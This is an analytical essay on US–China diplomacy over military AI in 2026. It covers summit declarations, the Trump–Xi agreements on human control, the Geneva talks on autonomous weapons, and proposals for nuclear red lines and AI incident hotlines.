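The United States and China have stopped endorsing the documents produced by the larger summits on military AI. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China didn't. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither joined the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The race may not be the only reason, since the documents had also become more specific and the American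 government had changed.

The two presidents have instead discussed AI directly. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the talk went no deeper, according to CNAS (2026). In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments but set no limit on any weapon. China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that the White House's account of the summit was mostly about economic ties.

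During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments added a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) calls such steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, make rivals less opaque to each other, and lower the risk of accidental escalation. She distinguishes them from arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI and have no verification or enforcement.

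Trump and Xi may have made progress when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement as ruling out a "major military operation" launched without a human. Read literally, the first version would forbid the automatic mode that American warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, while the second would allow it, along with many autonomous attacks that someone could call minor.

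China's account doesn't settle which rule the leaders meant. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", but the article never mentions military decisions. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). They may give more detail when the presidents meet again in Miami in mid-December.

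### The Geneva talks

Most other governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They have pursued one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before such weapons had spread. Few armies saw much need for those lasers, but many now think they need autonomous drones.

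After three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on September 4, 2026 on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down. In October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

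The convention's members met on November 16 to decide. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On November 21, the delegates settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

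*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), by The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write the text of the rules. The talks therefore achieved more than the title of Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) suggests. But any party can still block the text, and any text that is adopted may not be binding.

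The United States also opposed a mandate for a treaty. It mostly prefers that each country apply its own controls under the existing laws of war, and it had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. At the pace of the past few years, several generations of drones and models could appear in that time.

China's position is less clear. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban might not cover a weapon its operators could switch off. China could therefore support such a ban and keep most of what the PLA is building. The convention works by consensus, so China did at least accept the November decision.

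Fear of falling behind in AI plausibly explains the American position, but it is a weak explanation for the Russian one. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, and would have reason to resist new limits even if nobody else were racing.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one themselves. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Governments took that route to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined, though the treaty made landmines less acceptable. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to restrain the US–China race directly.

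### Bans, red lines and hotlines

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The first ban would still allow systems that shoot down missiles. The second is harder to apply, because governments would have to agree on how well someone must understand a weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025) recommends a definition based on how a weapon behaves, to separate weapons that use modern AI from older automatic weapons, which have different risks.

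Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. In Yang's *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (2026), he suggests that the two countries agree not to cross certain technical thresholds defined by scientists. Inspectors could perhaps verify a threshold on training by measuring chips and electricity. To verify a limit on how independently a drone behaves, they would have to inspect its software, with the same difficulties as any other software inspection.

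Two experts from the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks made narrower proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise a malfunctioning program might start one, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate.

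Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains that without a shared definition, both countries could use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. The two accounts of Shenzhen suggest that this concern is justified. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

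The victim of a cyberattack couldn't check whether the attacker had followed Sisson's rule, because an attack looks much the same whether a person or a program started it. But a government has a selfish reason to follow the rule anyway, since it doesn't want its own software to start a nuclear crisis, and rules that serve a government's own interests need the least verification.

A large American lead could weaken that self-interest and make the nuclear rule harder to keep. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. If China came to fear that American AI could destroy its command posts before anyone gave an order, it would have a reason to let a machine retaliate.

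Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to something suspicious, the other country might mistake the response for an attack, and both could retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or that they were still investigating.

The existing US–China hotline is not encouraging. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided how to respond. That may take days, but a cyber exchange between two AI systems could be over in minutes. A hotline would help more if duty officers on both sides were allowed to send a few agreed messages, such as "this was not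 authorized", without waiting for their leaders.

heise online's *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* reported an idea from the A Coruña summit for a shared database of incidents. This would require less of either government. It could help engineers avoid repeating a failure, although a military would probably leave out its most embarrassing cases.

### Does talk of a race close off talks?

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that competition can coexist with cooperation but that the two countries should avoid treating AI as a zero-sum or existential struggle. The bargaining model supports this concern. Claiming that whoever wins AI wins everything raises *V*, the value of winning, which makes the cost of racing seem small by comparison. Talk of a race may also make each side too confident in its own forecast.

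Fear of the race itself can also help. When the leader expected a 70 percent chance of winning and the follower expected 50, no deal was possible with losses from racing of 5 each. If those losses rise to 10 each, the leader will accept 60 and the follower 40, which is barely enough for them to agree to freeze at today's levels. If winning is then worth 200 instead of 100, a deal is again impossible. In 1922 the losses were financial, but with AI they could include an accident that hurts both countries.

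Another view is that American strength gets China to negotiate. Before Trump's trip in May, CNAS argued that he could show strength by seeking agreements on AI, starting with nuclear weapons. Cold War history partly supports this view. Nixon's administration justified its missile interceptors partly as a bargaining chip, and the Soviets did agree to limit such defenses. When the United States put new medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviets walked out of arms talks, but four years later the two countries agreed to destroy all such missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the American missiles don't fully explain the agreement.

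The diplomacy of 2026 is evidence against the claim that race talk prevents all cooperation. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" in mid-September, less than two weeks before he and Xi agreed on the incident channel. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on human involvement, and that American labs still had to keep their lead.

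But those agreements required very little of either country. Both want to avoid an accidental war, so they can set up a communication channel or endorse human control without giving up a weapon. A limit on the number of autonomous drones, or on the computing power used to train military models, would require at least one of them to give up something it expects to be good at. The United States may have its best bargaining position while it is still ahead, as it was with multiple warheads before 1973, but its leaders also see the least need for a deal then.
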